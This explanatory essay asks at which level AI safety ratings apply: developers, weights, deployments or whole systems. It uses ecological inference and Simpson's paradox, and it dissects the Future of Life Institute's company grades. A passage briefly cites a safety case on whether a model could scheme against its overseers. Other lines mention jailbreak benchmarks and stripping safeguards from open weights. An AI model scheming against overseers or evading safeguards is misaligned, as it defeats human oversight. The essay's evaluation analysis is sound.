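# Whether AI safety ratings should attach to developers, model weights, deployments or whole systems

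## What a safety rating can be attached to

An AI safety rating is a published judgement about how likely something is to cause harm, or how well somebody guards against harm. It can be a letter grade, a label such as "high risk", or a test score. Charities, government institutes, academics and AI companies all issue these ratings, but they rate different kinds of things. Some grade the company that trains a model, some test the model, some try out a finished app as a teenager would, and a few study an app in use by its actual users. Readers then apply the ratings to things they did not cover. For example, a school might take a company's good grade as a reason to trust an app that runs on the company's model.

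### From the developer to the classroom

Suppose a company trains a language model and decides how to test, secure and release it. That company is the model's developer. Training sets the model's weights, the numbers (usually billions of them) that determine how it responds to input. The developer saves the weights many times during training, and each saved version is called a checkpoint. The developer puts one checkpoint online for anyone to download, which makes the model open-weight.

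Weights do nothing until somebody runs them, and the computers that can run a large model are expensive. So a second company, the host, runs the model in its data centre and sells access through an application programming interface (API), which lets other programs send the model requests and receive replies. To serve more customers on each chip, the host quantizes the weights, which means storing each number with less precision, perhaps in 8 bits where the developer used 16. This saves memory and may slightly change the model's answers.

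A software firm wants to sell a maths tutoring app. It first fine-tunes a model, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples, in this case transcripts of good tutoring. This produces a new set of weights. The firm then writes a system prompt, the standing instructions that its software places before every conversation. Here the instructions are to stick to mathematics and not to give the answer away. The firm also builds a scaffold, which is software that gives a model tools, memory and repeated attempts at a task. The scaffold supplies a calculator and a record of the pupil's past mistakes, and it makes the model check its working before the pupil sees anything. A filter blocks unsuitable messages from both the pupil and the model.

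A school buys the app. Pupils use it in class, teachers can read the conversations, and a named member of staff gets an alert if a pupil writes about self-harm.

If a parent now asks whether "the AI" is safe, the question could be about any of four things:

- the developer, with its policies, staff and security;
- the weights, as the developer released them or as somebody later changed them;
- the deployment, which is the model as people can use it, with its instructions, filters, settings, tools and host (here, the tutoring app);
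- the whole system, which is the deployment together with the other software, people, procedures and surroundings that affect whether harm occurs (here, the teachers, the alert and whoever answers it as well).

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) uses slightly different categories. It separates an AI model, such as GPT-5, from an AI system, such as ChatGPT, which combines several models with a chat interface, web access and other parts. This "system" is roughly the deployment in the list above, and it doesn't include the teacher.

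### What can change under the same name

Outsiders assessing a developer mostly see documents. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades nine companies on published material, benchmark results and the companies' answers to a survey. Auditors with special access can also read internal records or interview staff. All of this can change. The same institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause unilaterally if their models neared agreed danger thresholds. A company's executives, board and owners make such changes. The school in the example has no say in them, and the software firm has very little influence beyond threatening to switch supplier.

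Of the four units, model weights seem the most stable, because a checkpoint is a file that does not change. Anyone who has the file can test it as often as they like. For its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) downloaded a Chinese open-weight model and ran it on servers it controlled. CAISI did not test the model through the developer's API or any other host's, and it warned that results from those APIs might differ, especially on security and safeguards.

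CAISI could not test the weights alone, because testing weights always means testing a small deployment that the tester has built for the purpose. Its staff had to choose a precision, a scaffold, a budget for each task and the wording of the instructions. They chose the 8-bit version, which is apparently the one Z.ai serves to its own users. On the mathematics tests they used a prompt from Z.ai, and scores were 5–10% lower without it.

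A model's name can also cover more than one weight file. "GLM-5.2" refers to both the 16-bit and the 8-bit version, and people may keep using the name for copies they have fine-tuned. Anyone can change open weights, but only the developer, or a customer it allows to fine-tune, can change closed ones. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) points out that a provider cannot alter or withdraw weights after releasing them, while anyone with a copy can remove the safeguards and pass it on.

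A rating of weights can remain correct for those weights but become outdated if users move to a newer release. CAISI dated its assessment July 8, 2026, and Z.ai released GLM-5.3 on August 14, according to NIST, the standards agency that houses CAISI. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) compares reviews of models, systems and company governance, and describes model reviews as losing their value fastest.

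Anyone can open an account and try a deployment, but few people can read its system prompt or find out which of several models produced a given reply. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) lists what a company can change while the checkpoint stays the same, including system prompts, input and output filters, the routing of requests among models, retrieval sources, tools, memory, rate limits, monitoring thresholds and personalisation. In the tutoring chain, the software firm controls most of these settings and the host controls some. If the firm rents a closed model instead, the developer can make changes too.

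In its report, CAISI uses the name "GPT-5.5" for two configurations. It tested the model's capabilities with the system-level safeguards off, so that refusals would not hide what the model could do, and then turned the safeguards on to test the safeguards themselves. Both choices make sense, and CAISI explains them, but a reader who takes only the name and a number from a chart will not know which configuration the number describes.

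Ratings for the public can also be imprecise about what they cover. Common Sense Media (2025), a US non-profit that rates media and technology for families, rated ChatGPT "High Risk" for teenagers and correctly described it as a collection of models. But its website lists a "High" risk assessment under the heading "Chat GPT 5", which reads like the name of a single model.

### When people are part of the system

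The whole system is the hardest unit to observe, because someone has to go and watch it in use. One real trial comes close to the invented chain. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025) describes how Google and the maths platform Eedi worked with 165 pupils in five UK secondary schools. Google fine-tuned LearnLM from its Gemini 2.0 Flash model and connected it to Eedi through a custom API. Eedi's software assembled a system prompt with the question, the pupil's wrong answer and the misconception behind it. Seventeen expert tutors shared the work of reading LearnLM's drafts, and no message reached a pupil until a tutor had approved, edited or replaced it.

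LearnLM drafted 3,617 messages, and tutors approved 74.4% of them without edits. A later review found five factual errors and no harmful content. These counts describe drafts, so they are evidence about the deployment, whereas the pupils read messages produced by the whole system, including the tutors. The review covered the drafts that tutors had edited or rewritten, so it would probably not have included a mistake that a tutor had approved.

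A system like this can change without any change to its software. When asked for LearnLM's most useful feature, 82.4% of the tutors chose help with supporting several pupils at once. If a platform responded by doubling each tutor's load, the weights, prompt and app would stay the same, but the checking might be much less thorough. The platform's managers, the school and the tutors can all make such a change. A whole system also rarely has its own name, so people tend to call it by the name of the app or the model.

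A whole system's safety rating can depend on how people respond when something goes wrong, which a test of the model weights can't measure. For *Some AI Mental Health Apps Are Actively Harmful for Teens* (2026), Common Sense Media's researchers held more than 3,100 exchanges with five therapy apps. They rated Wysa, which teenagers can download for themselves, an "unacceptable" risk, partly because no human was there to notice when the app went wrong. Two apps for schools, Alongside and Sonar, did much better. When the researchers simulated a crisis, both had a trained person on the phone to the test account's guardian within 15 minutes.

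| Unit | A real assessment | Question it answers | Question readers often take it to answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Future of Life Institute's company grades | How good are this company's safety practices, as far as outsiders can tell? | Are this company's models safe? |
| Weights | CAISI's test of GLM-5.2 | What does this file do, and refuse to do, on CAISI's servers? | Is an app that runs GLM-5.2 safe? |
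| Deployment | Common Sense Media's rating of ChatGPT | How risky was this product for teenagers in October 2025? | How risky is GPT-5, in any product? |
| Whole system | The LearnLM trial in *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* | How did tutoring go when a tutor checked every message? | Can a school leave pupils alone with an AI tutor? |

### What people want a rating for

Which unit matters depends on how the rating will be used. A school buying an app wants to know about the version it will get. The Department for Education's *Generative AI* (2026), a set of product safety standards for England, reflects this. The supplier that deals with the school is responsible for assuring even the standards that only a company further up the supply chain can meet. Suppliers should also test new versions or models before release. The standards also extend beyond the product to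 the school, since the supplier should confirm the contact details of the school's safeguarding lead before activating the product.

Regulators need someone they can give orders to. They can fine a company or take a product off sale, but they have little control over a file that people have already downloaded. They therefore tend to favor rating units that have an owner, whether or not those units are the source of the danger.

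Brundage and colleagues report that some insurers now exclude AI harms altogether, and argue that audits could open up one market for covering developers and another for covering businesses that build on their models. An insurer of a developer has to consider stolen weights and models used only inside the company, while an insurer of a tutoring firm that uses the developer's model has to consider claims from parents.

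Assigning blame for an injury requires tracing its cause. If the app gives a pupil dangerous advice about dieting, the cause might be the original weights, fine-tuning that weakened the model's refusals, a filter that the host had loosened, or an alert that nobody at the school opened. To find out, an investigator needs a record of the exact configuration on that day, and a general rating of any one part of the system is a poor substitute. A rating from before the event can still matter, though. Brundage and colleagues note that the standard of care for using these systems is unsettled, so a firm that adopts one may later look negligent, and a credible audit would help it show that it had taken reasonable care.

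Grading the developer is appealing when the purpose is to press companies to improve, because their leaders can read the grade and respond. The Future of Life Institute attaches recommendations to each company's grade, such as publishing a full safety framework or a whistleblower policy. A company could do both without changing any model that a school uses, which would be a serious flaw in a buyer's guide but isn't one in a rating meant to put pressure on companies.

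### Moving a rating from one unit to another

People rarely have a rating of the exact thing they are deciding about, so they use a rating of something related, which requires an assumption. If the school judges the tutoring app's model by its developer's grade, it assumes that the company treats this model much like its others. A test of the downloaded weights applies to the host's copy only if quantization and fine-tuning did not change the tested behaviour, and to the app only if the system prompt, filter and scaffold do not make that behaviour worse. The app's own rating applies in the classroom only if teachers and pupils behave roughly as the raters assumed. It is also hard to judge the weights from classroom results, because a good year may show that the weights are harmless or that the teachers were catching the errors.

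Specialists can also lose track of which unit they are assessing. Google DeepMind wrote a safety case (a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe in a stated context) about whether a model could scheme against its overseers. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) reports that the outside reviewers had no description showing whether "AI model" meant the language model alone or also its scaffold, memory, tools and guardrails.

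The LearnLM trial raises a similar problem. The team explain in a footnote that Google has since built LearnLM's teaching abilities into the Gemini family, and they advise anyone who wants to replicate the findings to use Gemini 2.5 Pro. That may well be good advice, but the tutors in those five schools were checking LearnLM's drafts, so the count of five errors in 3,617 applies to LearnLM, and Gemini 2.5 Pro would need its own count.

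## What happens when a score moves between levels

A school that judges a tutoring app by its developer's record draws a conclusion about one member of a group from data about the whole group. Social scientists call this ecological inference, and they have argued about it for most of a century. "Ecological" here refers to statistics about areas, such as counties or voting precincts. Much of the work concerns elections, because officials publish vote totals for each precinct but the ballot is secret, so nobody can look up how the women in a precinct voted. Similarly, when a company publishes one failure rate for all its products, outsiders can't look up how often a particular product fails.

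### Robinson's census figures

The best-known warning is the sociologist W. S. Robinson's 1950 paper *Ecological Correlations and the Behavior of Individuals*, which used the 1930 US census to compare birthplace with illiteracy. Among people aged ten and over, 9.9% of those born abroad were illiterate, compared with 3.1% of those born in the United States. The correlation between foreign birth and illiteracy, on a scale from −1 to 1, was 0.118. When Robinson compared percentages for whole states instead, the correlation was −0.526, meaning that states with higher shares of immigrants tended to have less illiteracy. For the Census Bureau's nine large regions, it was −0.619.

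All three figures are correct. Immigrants were more likely to be illiterate, but they had mostly settled in places where native-born people read well. Anyone with only the state figures would probably have concluded that immigrants were the better readers. The mistake of assuming that what holds for groups also holds for their members is called the ecological fallacy.

Robinson explained the gap with an identity that is true of any data. The covariance of two variables (the average product of their deviations from their means) splits exactly into a part due to differences between group averages and a part due to differences among members of the same group. Let *a* be the share of the first variable's variance that lies between groups, and *b* the same share for the second variable. Dividing the covariance by the two standard deviations gives:

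total correlation = √(ab) × between-group correlation + √((1 − a)(1 − b)) × within-group correlation

If the groups have similar averages, *a* and *b* are small and the between-group correlation hardly affects the total correlation. Suppose a tenth of the variance in each variable lies between groups, the between-group correlation is −0.6 and the within-group correlation is 0.2. The total correlation is then 0.1 × (−0.6) + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.12. So a strong negative correlation between groups can coexist with a weak positive one among individuals, roughly as in the census.

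The same thing can happen with developers in place of states and models in place of people. Suppose companies that publish longer safety reports tend to have models that refuse more dangerous requests. It doesn't follow that, within one company, the model with the longest report refuses the most. A correlation can also be much stronger among groups than among individuals. For race and illiteracy, Robinson found a correlation of 0.203 among individuals, 0.773 among states and 0.946 among the nine regions. The Future of Life Institute's index also covers nine companies, so its grades might correlate strongly with the companies' results on some test of their models, even if the correlation among individual models is weak.

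Individual correlations can sometimes be inferred from group correlations, so Robinson's conclusion that one cannot stand in for the other is a little too strong. Kuriwaki and McCartan (2026), in *The Role of Confounders and Linearity in Ecological Inference*, look at the 1968 presidential election, in which the segregationist George Wallace ran as a third-party candidate. In South Carolina, counties with more Black residents gave Wallace fewer votes, which correctly suggests that Black voters did not support him. In North Carolina, counties with more Black residents gave him more votes, but the same reasoning would be badly wrong there. His support in those counties came from white voters, and in a survey covering the former Confederate states, only 0.3% of Black voters reported voting for him. Somebody with only the county figures could not have known in which state the inference was correct.

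Reasoning in the opposite direction also fails with Robinson's data. A person who knew only that immigrants were more often illiterate would wrongly expect more illiteracy in states with many immigrants. This mistake is the atomistic fallacy, assuming that what holds for members or parts also holds for the group or whole. For example, each of several models might fail less often when it has longer to reason, while the companies whose models reason longest have the highest failure rates because they sell those models for harder jobs. A simpler version is calling a company safe because tests of all its models found nothing wrong, when nobody checked whether an intruder could steal the weights.

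### How far one product can be from the average

A company average puts some limits on what a single product can be like. Otis Dudley Duncan and Beverly Davis worked out these limits in 1953, and they require no statistical assumptions. King, Rosen and Tanner (2004) restate them for voters in *Information in Ecological Inference*. If a precinct has 150 African-American residents and 87 people voted, then between 0 and 87 of those residents voted.

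For AI products, let R be the share of all a company's conversations that end in some kind of failure, and let w be one product's share of the conversations. Call the product's own failure rate p, and the rate for everything else the company runs q. The company's failures are the product's plus all the others, so:

R = wp + (1 − w)q

Solving for p gives:

p = (R − (1 − w)q) / w

An outsider doesn't know q, but it must lie between 0 and 1. If q is 0, the product accounts for every failure and p = R/w. If q is 1, everything else fails every time and p = (R − (1 − w))/w. Since p must also lie between 0 and 1, the limits are:

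max(0, (R − (1 − w))/w) ≤ p ≤ min(1, R/w)

Suppose the company's overall failure rate is 2% and the tutoring app has 10% of the traffic. Out of a million conversations, 20,000 would be failures and 100,000 would take place in the app. The app could account for all of the failures or none, so its own failure rate could be anywhere from 0 to 20%.

If an app handles a share w of the company's traffic, its failure rate can be at most 1/w times the company average. With an average of 2%, an app with half the traffic could fail at most 4% of the time, but one with 2% of the traffic or less could fail every time. The lower limit is zero unless the app has more than 98% of the traffic. A low company average can therefore rule out disaster in a major product, but it can almost never show that a particular product has a problem, and it is no use to buyers of a small one.

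Even these limits hold only if R is an average over known traffic. A developer's letter grade for its policies and published documents is not an average of its products' failure rates, so it puts no limits on any of those rates.

### Estimating the missing numbers

Researchers can get a single estimate instead of a range by comparing many groups with different compositions. The sociologist Leo Goodman described the standard method, also in 1953. For example, the company might publish its overall failure rate for each country, along with the tutoring app's share of traffic there. In this example, 1.4% of conversations fail where the app has 10% of the traffic, and 2.2% fail where it has 30%. A straight line through these two points reaches 5% at a share of 100%, which is the method's estimate of the app's failure rate, and 1% at a share of zero, which is the estimate for everything else. With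 more countries, a regression finds the line that fits best.

This is right on average only if each product's failure rate is unrelated to the app's share of the traffic. But perhaps heavy use of a tutoring app is a sign of a young population, and young people get into more trouble with all the company's products. The app might fail 1% of the time in both countries while the other products fail 1.4% of the time in one and 2.7% in the other. The published figures would be the same, and the estimate of 5% would be five times too high. Sometimes the result is impossible. In part of one Wisconsin congressional district, Kuriwaki and McCartan found that the regression line implied 102% of Donald Trump's voters had also voted for the local Republican congressman.

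In a 1997 book, the political scientist Gary King combined Goodman's regression with Duncan and Davis's limits. For each group, the formula linking R, p and q restricts p and q to a line of possible pairs. King assumes that the true pairs for all the groups form a single cluster, with a bell-shaped distribution cut off at 0 and 1. His method uses all the groups to estimate where the cluster is, then gives most weight to the part of each group's line that passes near it. This produces estimates for each group and overall, all within the possible range, along with a measure of uncertainty.

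The method relies on its assumptions more in some cases than in others. King and colleagues describe a precinct where 88% of voting-age residents were Black and 19% of all voting-age residents voted. Arithmetic alone puts turnout among the Black residents between 7% and 21%. Turnout among the white residents could be anything from 0 to 100%, so an estimate for them has to come mostly from the model. King also assumes that precincts' results are independent of one another once their compositions are taken into account, and that a precinct's composition is unrelated to how each group there votes. He and his colleagues call this last assumption by far the most critical. An extended version of the method relaxes it by adjusting for measured characteristics of each precinct.

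Before King's book, the statistician David Freedman, with Klein and colleagues (1990), argued in *Ecological Regression and Voting Rights* that ecological regression rests on strong assumptions that the data in a voting-rights case did not support. They had been consultants to a law firm in the case. After the book came out, Freedman and three co-authors tested King's method on data for which they knew the true values. Their 1998 review, reprinted as *On “Solutions” to the Ecological Inference Problem* (2009), reports that the method's results were far from the truth and similar to those of ordinary ecological regression.

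A much cruder method did better in their tests. The "neighborhood model" assumes that everyone in a precinct votes alike, whatever their ethnicity. If a Hispanic candidate gets 90 votes in a precinct where 100 of 500 registered voters are Hispanic, the model attributes 18 of the votes to Hispanic voters. The school makes the same assumption when it applies the company's average failure rate to the tutoring app. Applying an average this way sometimes works better than a more sophisticated method, but Kuriwaki and McCartan point out that it also rests on a strong assumption, which generally can't hold for both precincts and counties.

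King (1999), in *The Future of Ecological Inference Research*, replied that the reviewers had raised interesting issues but had got some things wrong. In *Rejoinder to King* (2009), Freedman's group accepted that the method works when its assumptions hold. They objected that its margins of error are unreliable when the assumptions fail, and that King's diagnostic checks do not distinguish the two cases. They added that group totals generally do not contain enough information to recover the behaviour of subgroups, so a better diagnostic would not fully solve the problem.

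Recent evidence mostly supports Freedman on this. Kuriwaki and McCartan show that King's basic model needs the same assumption as Goodman's regression to give the right overall answer. They tested several methods on North Carolina's voter file, which records the race and party registration of 5.1 million people. In the file, 73.8% of Black voters and 19.5% of white voters were registered Democrats, a gap of 54 percentage points. King's method estimated a gap of 72 points, mainly because Black voters in heavily Black precincts, which have a large effect on the estimate, were more Democratic than Black voters elsewhere. A newer method that accounted for income, education and similar factors reduced the error. Every method they tried overstated the gap but got its direction right, which may be enough for some purposes.

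Election researchers accept this because they can't see individual ballots. Someone worried about a tutoring app can usually open an account and test it, and its developer could publish a failure rate for each product. It would be odd to use a regression when either is possible.

### When the safer developer has the worse average

Averages can also mislead people who are comparing two companies. Suppose that two developers each sell a coding assistant and a companion app, which people use for friendship and emotional support. Each developer handles 100,000 conversations, and these are the failures:

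| Product | Developer A | Developer B |
|---|---|---|
| Coding assistant | 100 of 20,000 (0.5%) | 900 of 90,000 (1%) |
| Companion app | 3,200 of 80,000 (4%) | 500 of 10,000 (5%) |
| All products | 3,300 of 100,000 (3.3%) | 1,400 of 100,000 (1.4%) |

Developer A is safer than Developer B on both products, but its overall failure rate is more than twice as high. This is a case of Simpson's paradox, in which a comparison that holds within every category reverses when the categories are combined. The reversal happens here because companion apps are riskier than coding assistants and account for 80% of A's traffic but 10% of B's. With B's mix of traffic, A's overall rate would be 0.85%.

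A parent choosing a companion app should prefer A's. A regulator who wants to know where harm is happening has good reason to look at the totals, since A's companion app failed 3,200 times. But a regulator who penalised companies for their overall rates would give A an incentive to stop selling its companion app, because A's overall rate would then drop to 0.5%. If all the app's users moved to B's app and B's failure rate stayed the same, those 80,000 conversations would produce 4,000 failures instead of 3,200.

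Splitting the figures by product doesn't guarantee a fair comparison either. If most of A's companion users are teenagers and most of B's are adults, splitting the 4% and 5% further by age might change which company looks safer.

### Predicting an untested model

Developers often have some untested models, and people guess about these from the tested ones. How well this works depends on how similar a developer's models are. The usual measure of this similarity is the intraclass correlation, ρ, which is the share of the total variation in scores that lies between developers rather than within them. When ρ is 0, knowing who made a model doesn't help predict its score, and when ρ is 1, all of a developer's models score the same.

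More formally, a model's score is the overall mean, plus an effect shared by all of its developer's models, plus a remainder of its own. If the developer effects have variance τ² and the remainders have variance σ², then:

ρ = τ² / (τ² + σ²)

Now suppose a tester averages the scores of n models from each developer. The remainders partly cancel, so the averages have variance τ² + σ²/n. An untested model from the same developer shares only the developer effect with that average, so their covariance is τ². Squaring the covariance and dividing by the two variances gives the share of the variance among untested models that the averages explain:

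explained share = ρ × nρ / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

The fraction on the right measures how well n tests estimate the developer effect, and it approaches 1 as n grows. More testing does not change the ρ in front, which measures how much the developer effect matters for an untested model.

| ρ | 1 model tested | 5 models tested | 20 models tested | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 4% | 11% | 17% | 20% |
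| 0.4 | 16% | 31% | 37% | 40% |
| 0.8 | 64% | 76% | 79% | 80% |

With ρ at 0.4, testing one model from each developer explains 16% of the variance in scores among untested models from all developers. Testing five explains 31%, and the share never exceeds 40%. This reduces prediction error rather little. On a test where scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, a guess that ignores the developer will typically be off by about 10 points. Testing five models from each developer lowers that to 8.3, and testing an unlimited number lowers it only to 7.7. The average score of a developer's tested models gives the same prediction for all its untested models, so it can't help anyone choose between them.

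ρ depends on the test and the models, and there is no reason to expect it to be the same for dangerous knowledge as for bad advice to teenagers. *AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) analysed more than 4,000 models on a public leaderboard and found that differences between contributors accounted for about 9% of the variance in scores. This is suggestive at best for safety ratings, because the scores measured capability, many contributors had uploaded altered versions of other people's models, and the total variance included differences among the benchmarks.

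The formula also requires the tested models to be chosen at random from the developer's models, and they rarely are. Testers tend to choose the flagship, the model a developer presents as its most capable at the time. The flagship may have had the most safety work, or its extra capabilities may make it more dangerous, so it differs systematically from the cheaper and older models that many apps use. If every developer's flagship were safer than its other models by the same amount, the scores would be too high but the ranking of developers would still be correct. If one company puts all its effort into its flagship and another treats its models alike, the ranking can be wrong too. Testing ten successive flagships from each company would make the scores more precise but would not remove this bias.

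Tests of closely related models can also look like more evidence than they are. Hardy and colleagues note that many leaderboard entries are not independent because they are fine-tuned, merged or quantized versions of a small number of base models. In the extreme case, five tested models are effectively copies of one another, so the tester has learned about only one model. With ρ at 0.4, the explained share is then 16%, compared with 31% for five distinct models.

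### When sound steps do not make a sound chain

Ecological inference is easy to confuse with ecological validity, a psychology term for whether results from a test setting hold in everyday life. A company that measured failures in all its customers' real conversations would have a figure with high ecological validity, but applying that figure to one product would still be an ecological inference. A laboratory test of the exact app the school will use needs no inference from group to member, but pupils may not behave like the testers. For chatbots, a closely related concern is context validity, such as whether a result obtained through an API holds in the consumer app.

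A judgement about a real product usually has to cross several of these gaps. Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, argues that each step can be well supported even when the whole argument is not. Reynolds uses the philosopher Nelson Goodman's term "projectibility" for whether a result justifies a conclusion about unobserved cases (this is not the Leo Goodman of the regression). Nelson Goodman's example is the invented colour "grue". An emerald is grue if it is green and was first examined before a certain date, or if it is blue and was not examined before then. Before that date, every green emerald anyone has examined is also grue, so the observations fit "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well, but the two claims imply different colours for emeralds first examined from that date on.

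Benchmarks have a more ordinary version of this problem. A model that answers legal questions correctly when given the relevant text might be good at legal reasoning, or it might only be good at questions that come with the text. The score is consistent with both explanations, but they lead to different predictions about how well the model will do when a lawyer's request requires it to find the law first. Adding more questions of the same kind won't settle which explanation is right.

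Reynolds's main claim is that two inferences can each be warranted without their combination being warranted. To check whether they can be joined, Reynolds compares five things on either side: the object tested, the population of cases, the conditions, the outcome measured and the period. In the tutoring example, CAISI-style tests cover the bare weights, while a study of pupils covers the app with its prompt and filter. The cases, conditions and outcomes also differ, even though both could be described as tests of "the model".

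Two studies can both be accurate and still miss a common failure. In one of Reynolds's invented cases, a model answers 90% of legal questions correctly when given the relevant text, and lawyers catch 99% of the fabricated citations in drafts from an application that searches a legal database. Yet a fifth of the final memos are defective, because the application misses a crucial precedent in 20% of requests. Neither study measured these omissions, since the benchmark did not involve searching and the lawyers were checking the citations in front of them, not looking for missing ones.

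Something similar has happened with commercial legal research tools, which companies advertised as free of hallucinations because they drew on authoritative databases. Reynolds cites an evaluation by Magesh and colleagues, who found that tools from both LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters hallucinated on more than 17% of queries.

A chain can also fail when all five descriptions match. Suppose one study finds that models with higher benchmark scores produce fewer defective drafts, and another finds that reviewers catch 90% of those defects. Combining the two findings requires assuming that reviewers catch the same share of every model's defects, which might well be false. Suppose the high-scoring model produces 10 defective drafts in 100 and the low-scoring model produces 30. The high scorer's defects are mostly omissions, and reviewers catch 6 of the 10. The low scorer's are obvious inventions,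 and reviewers catch all 30. Overall, reviewers catch 36 of 40, or 90%. Applying that average to both models predicts 1 remaining defect for the high scorer and 3 for the low scorer. The actual numbers are 4 and 0, so the model with the better benchmark score gives the worse final result.

The average catch rate doesn't show this, and test reports often give only averages. Reynolds describes a dataset in which researchers added irrelevant text to benchmark questions. In the median comparison, the overall score changed by less than one percentage point, but the scores on individual questions moved by almost seven points on average, some up and some down. If a developer publishes only the overall score, a buyer can't tell whether the model got worse at the buyer's kind of question.

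All this is arguably close to common sense. Reynolds concedes that existing theories of test validity already allow for the principle, and offers the field-by-field comparison as a way to apply it when different organisations produce different parts of the evidence. That seems right, and the comparison is probably more useful than the principle.

It is often better to test the thing in question directly than to infer its performance from a score at another level. Reynolds imagines a law firm that tries an application on its own past requests, with lawyers reviewing every draft. For questions about whether a termination clause is enforceable, 38 of 200 drafts have a substantive defect before review and 1 does afterwards. For questions about how much notice an employee should get, the figures are 52 before and 18 after. The firm could reasonably start using the application for termination clauses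 without knowing whether the underlying model is good at legal reasoning in general. The results would not justify using it for notice periods, even though both are questions of employment law and the application and review procedure are the same.

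## How company safety grades are made

Few schools could run a trial like the law firm's, and a buyer who can't test an app may look up its developer's grade instead. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, grades developers about twice a year in its AI Safety Index. The Summer 2026 edition is the fourth.

### From evidence to a letter

The Institute chose nine companies, mainly because they build some of the most capable models. Its staff gathered evidence on 37 narrow indicators, such as whether a company watermarks its output or pays outsiders to find flaws in its safeguards. They used company documents, benchmark results and news reports up to June 3, 2026, and sent every company a 35-question survey. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai replied. Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI did not, though xAI had replied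 to the previous survey.

The indicators fall into six domains. Seven outside experts, most of them professors of machine learning or AI governance, read the evidence and gave each company a letter grade in some or all of the domains. They did not grade individual indicators, and the Institute set no weights within a domain, so one reviewer could give most weight to incidents and another to benchmarks. The Institute then converted the letters to numbers (4.0 for an A, 2.3 for a C+, 0 for an F), averaged the reviewers' grades within each domain, and averaged the six domain scores.

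| Company | Score | Overall | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Governance | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | C+ | B- | B- | D+ | B | B+ |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B- |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | C+ | C | C | D | C- | B- |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | D+ | D- | C- | F | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D- | F | C- | D- | F | F | D |
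| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D- | F | C- | D- | F | D- | D |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | D- | F | D | F | F | D |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | F | D- | F | F | F | D- |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | F | F | F | F | F | D- |

The numerical scores are more informative than the letter grades. Anthropic got a C+ with a score of 2.66, just below the 2.7 that a B- is worth, so the Future of Life Institute evidently rounds down. The same rule makes OpenAI's 2.28 a C, which is the grade on the Institute's scorecard, although one line of the full report says C+. OpenAI had a C+ in the previous edition with a score of 2.31, so a drop of 0.03 lowered its grade. If the Institute rounded to the nearest grade, OpenAI would have kept its C+, Anthropic would have a B-, and the finding that no company scored above a C+ would be false.

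Small differences between companies' scores also mean little. If four reviewers graded a domain and one of them had given Alibaba Cloud a D instead of a D-, its overall score would have risen by 0.3 / (4 × 6), or about 0.013, enough to overtake Z.ai. The Institute keeps individual grades confidential, so outsiders can't tell how much the reviewers disagreed.

Averaging the domains equally also gives some indicators much more influence than others. Existential Safety, which covers preparation for AI that matches or exceeds human abilities, has four indicators. Information Sharing has ten, including whether a company answered the Institute's own survey. If a reviewer weighted the indicators within each domain equally, each one in Existential Safety would make up 1/24 of the overall score and each one in Information Sharing 1/60.

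### What the 37 indicators observe

Most of the indicators concern what a company does or writes. Sorting them takes some judgement, because reviewers learn about much of a company's conduct from documents it wrote itself, but a reasonable count is:

- 22 on company conduct, such as testing for dangerous capabilities, lobbying, military work and funding outside research;
- 10 on documents, such as the safety framework, the whistleblowing policy and published system prompts;
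- 4 on tests of a flagship model, each covering a benchmark or a collection of them;
- 1 on incidents involving the company's products, and how it responded.

Six of the conduct indicators make up the Risk Assessment domain, which covers how each company tested its current flagship model. A company that tested its flagship thoroughly but released a cheaper model with hardly any testing would not lose marks in this domain, at least under the definitions the reviewers received.

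All the benchmarks are in the Current Harms domain, which makes up a sixth of the overall score. Moving a company from F to A in that domain adds 4.0 / 6, or 0.67, which is about the gap between Anthropic and Google DeepMind (0.65). But the domain also has five other indicators, covering watermarking, privacy, protection against harmful fine-tuning, incidents and military use. If all nine indicators had equal weight, going from F to A on the four benchmarks alone would add only 0.30. Mistral had the worst average on all four benchmark indicators, and on the same assumption, perfect results would raise its overall score from 0.33 to 0.63, which is still an F.

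### Which model stood for each company

The grading sheets show which model the reviewers considered. HELM Safety combines five tests, including one of resistance to jailbreaks (prompts written to get past a model's safeguards). AIR-Bench gives a model 5,694 requests that break laws or company policies and measures how often it appropriately refuses. TrustLLM covers truthfulness, fairness and privacy, among other things. The last column comes from the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit not connected to the government's CAISI, and averages six tests on which lower scores are better.

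| Company | Model in risk assessment | Model in benchmarks | HELM Safety | AIR-Bench | TrustLLM | Center for AI Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.7 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.96 | 0.86 | 0.62 | 34.8 |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.58 | 42.3 |
| Google DeepMind | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.87 | 0.77 | 0.57 | 57.7 |
| Meta | Muse Spark | Muse Spark | none | none | none | none |
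| Z.ai | GLM 5 | GLM 5.1 | 0.81 | 0.94 | 0.58 | 54.5 |
| Alibaba Cloud | Qwen 3.5 Max | Qwen 3.6 Max preview | 0.98 | 0.86 | 0.60 | 56.3 |
| xAI | Grok 4.1 | Grok 4.3 | 0.87 | 0.77 | 0.57 | 47.1 |
| DeepSeek | V4 | V4 Pro | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.57 | 60.2 |
| Mistral | Large 3 | Large 2512 | 0.67 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 69.3 |

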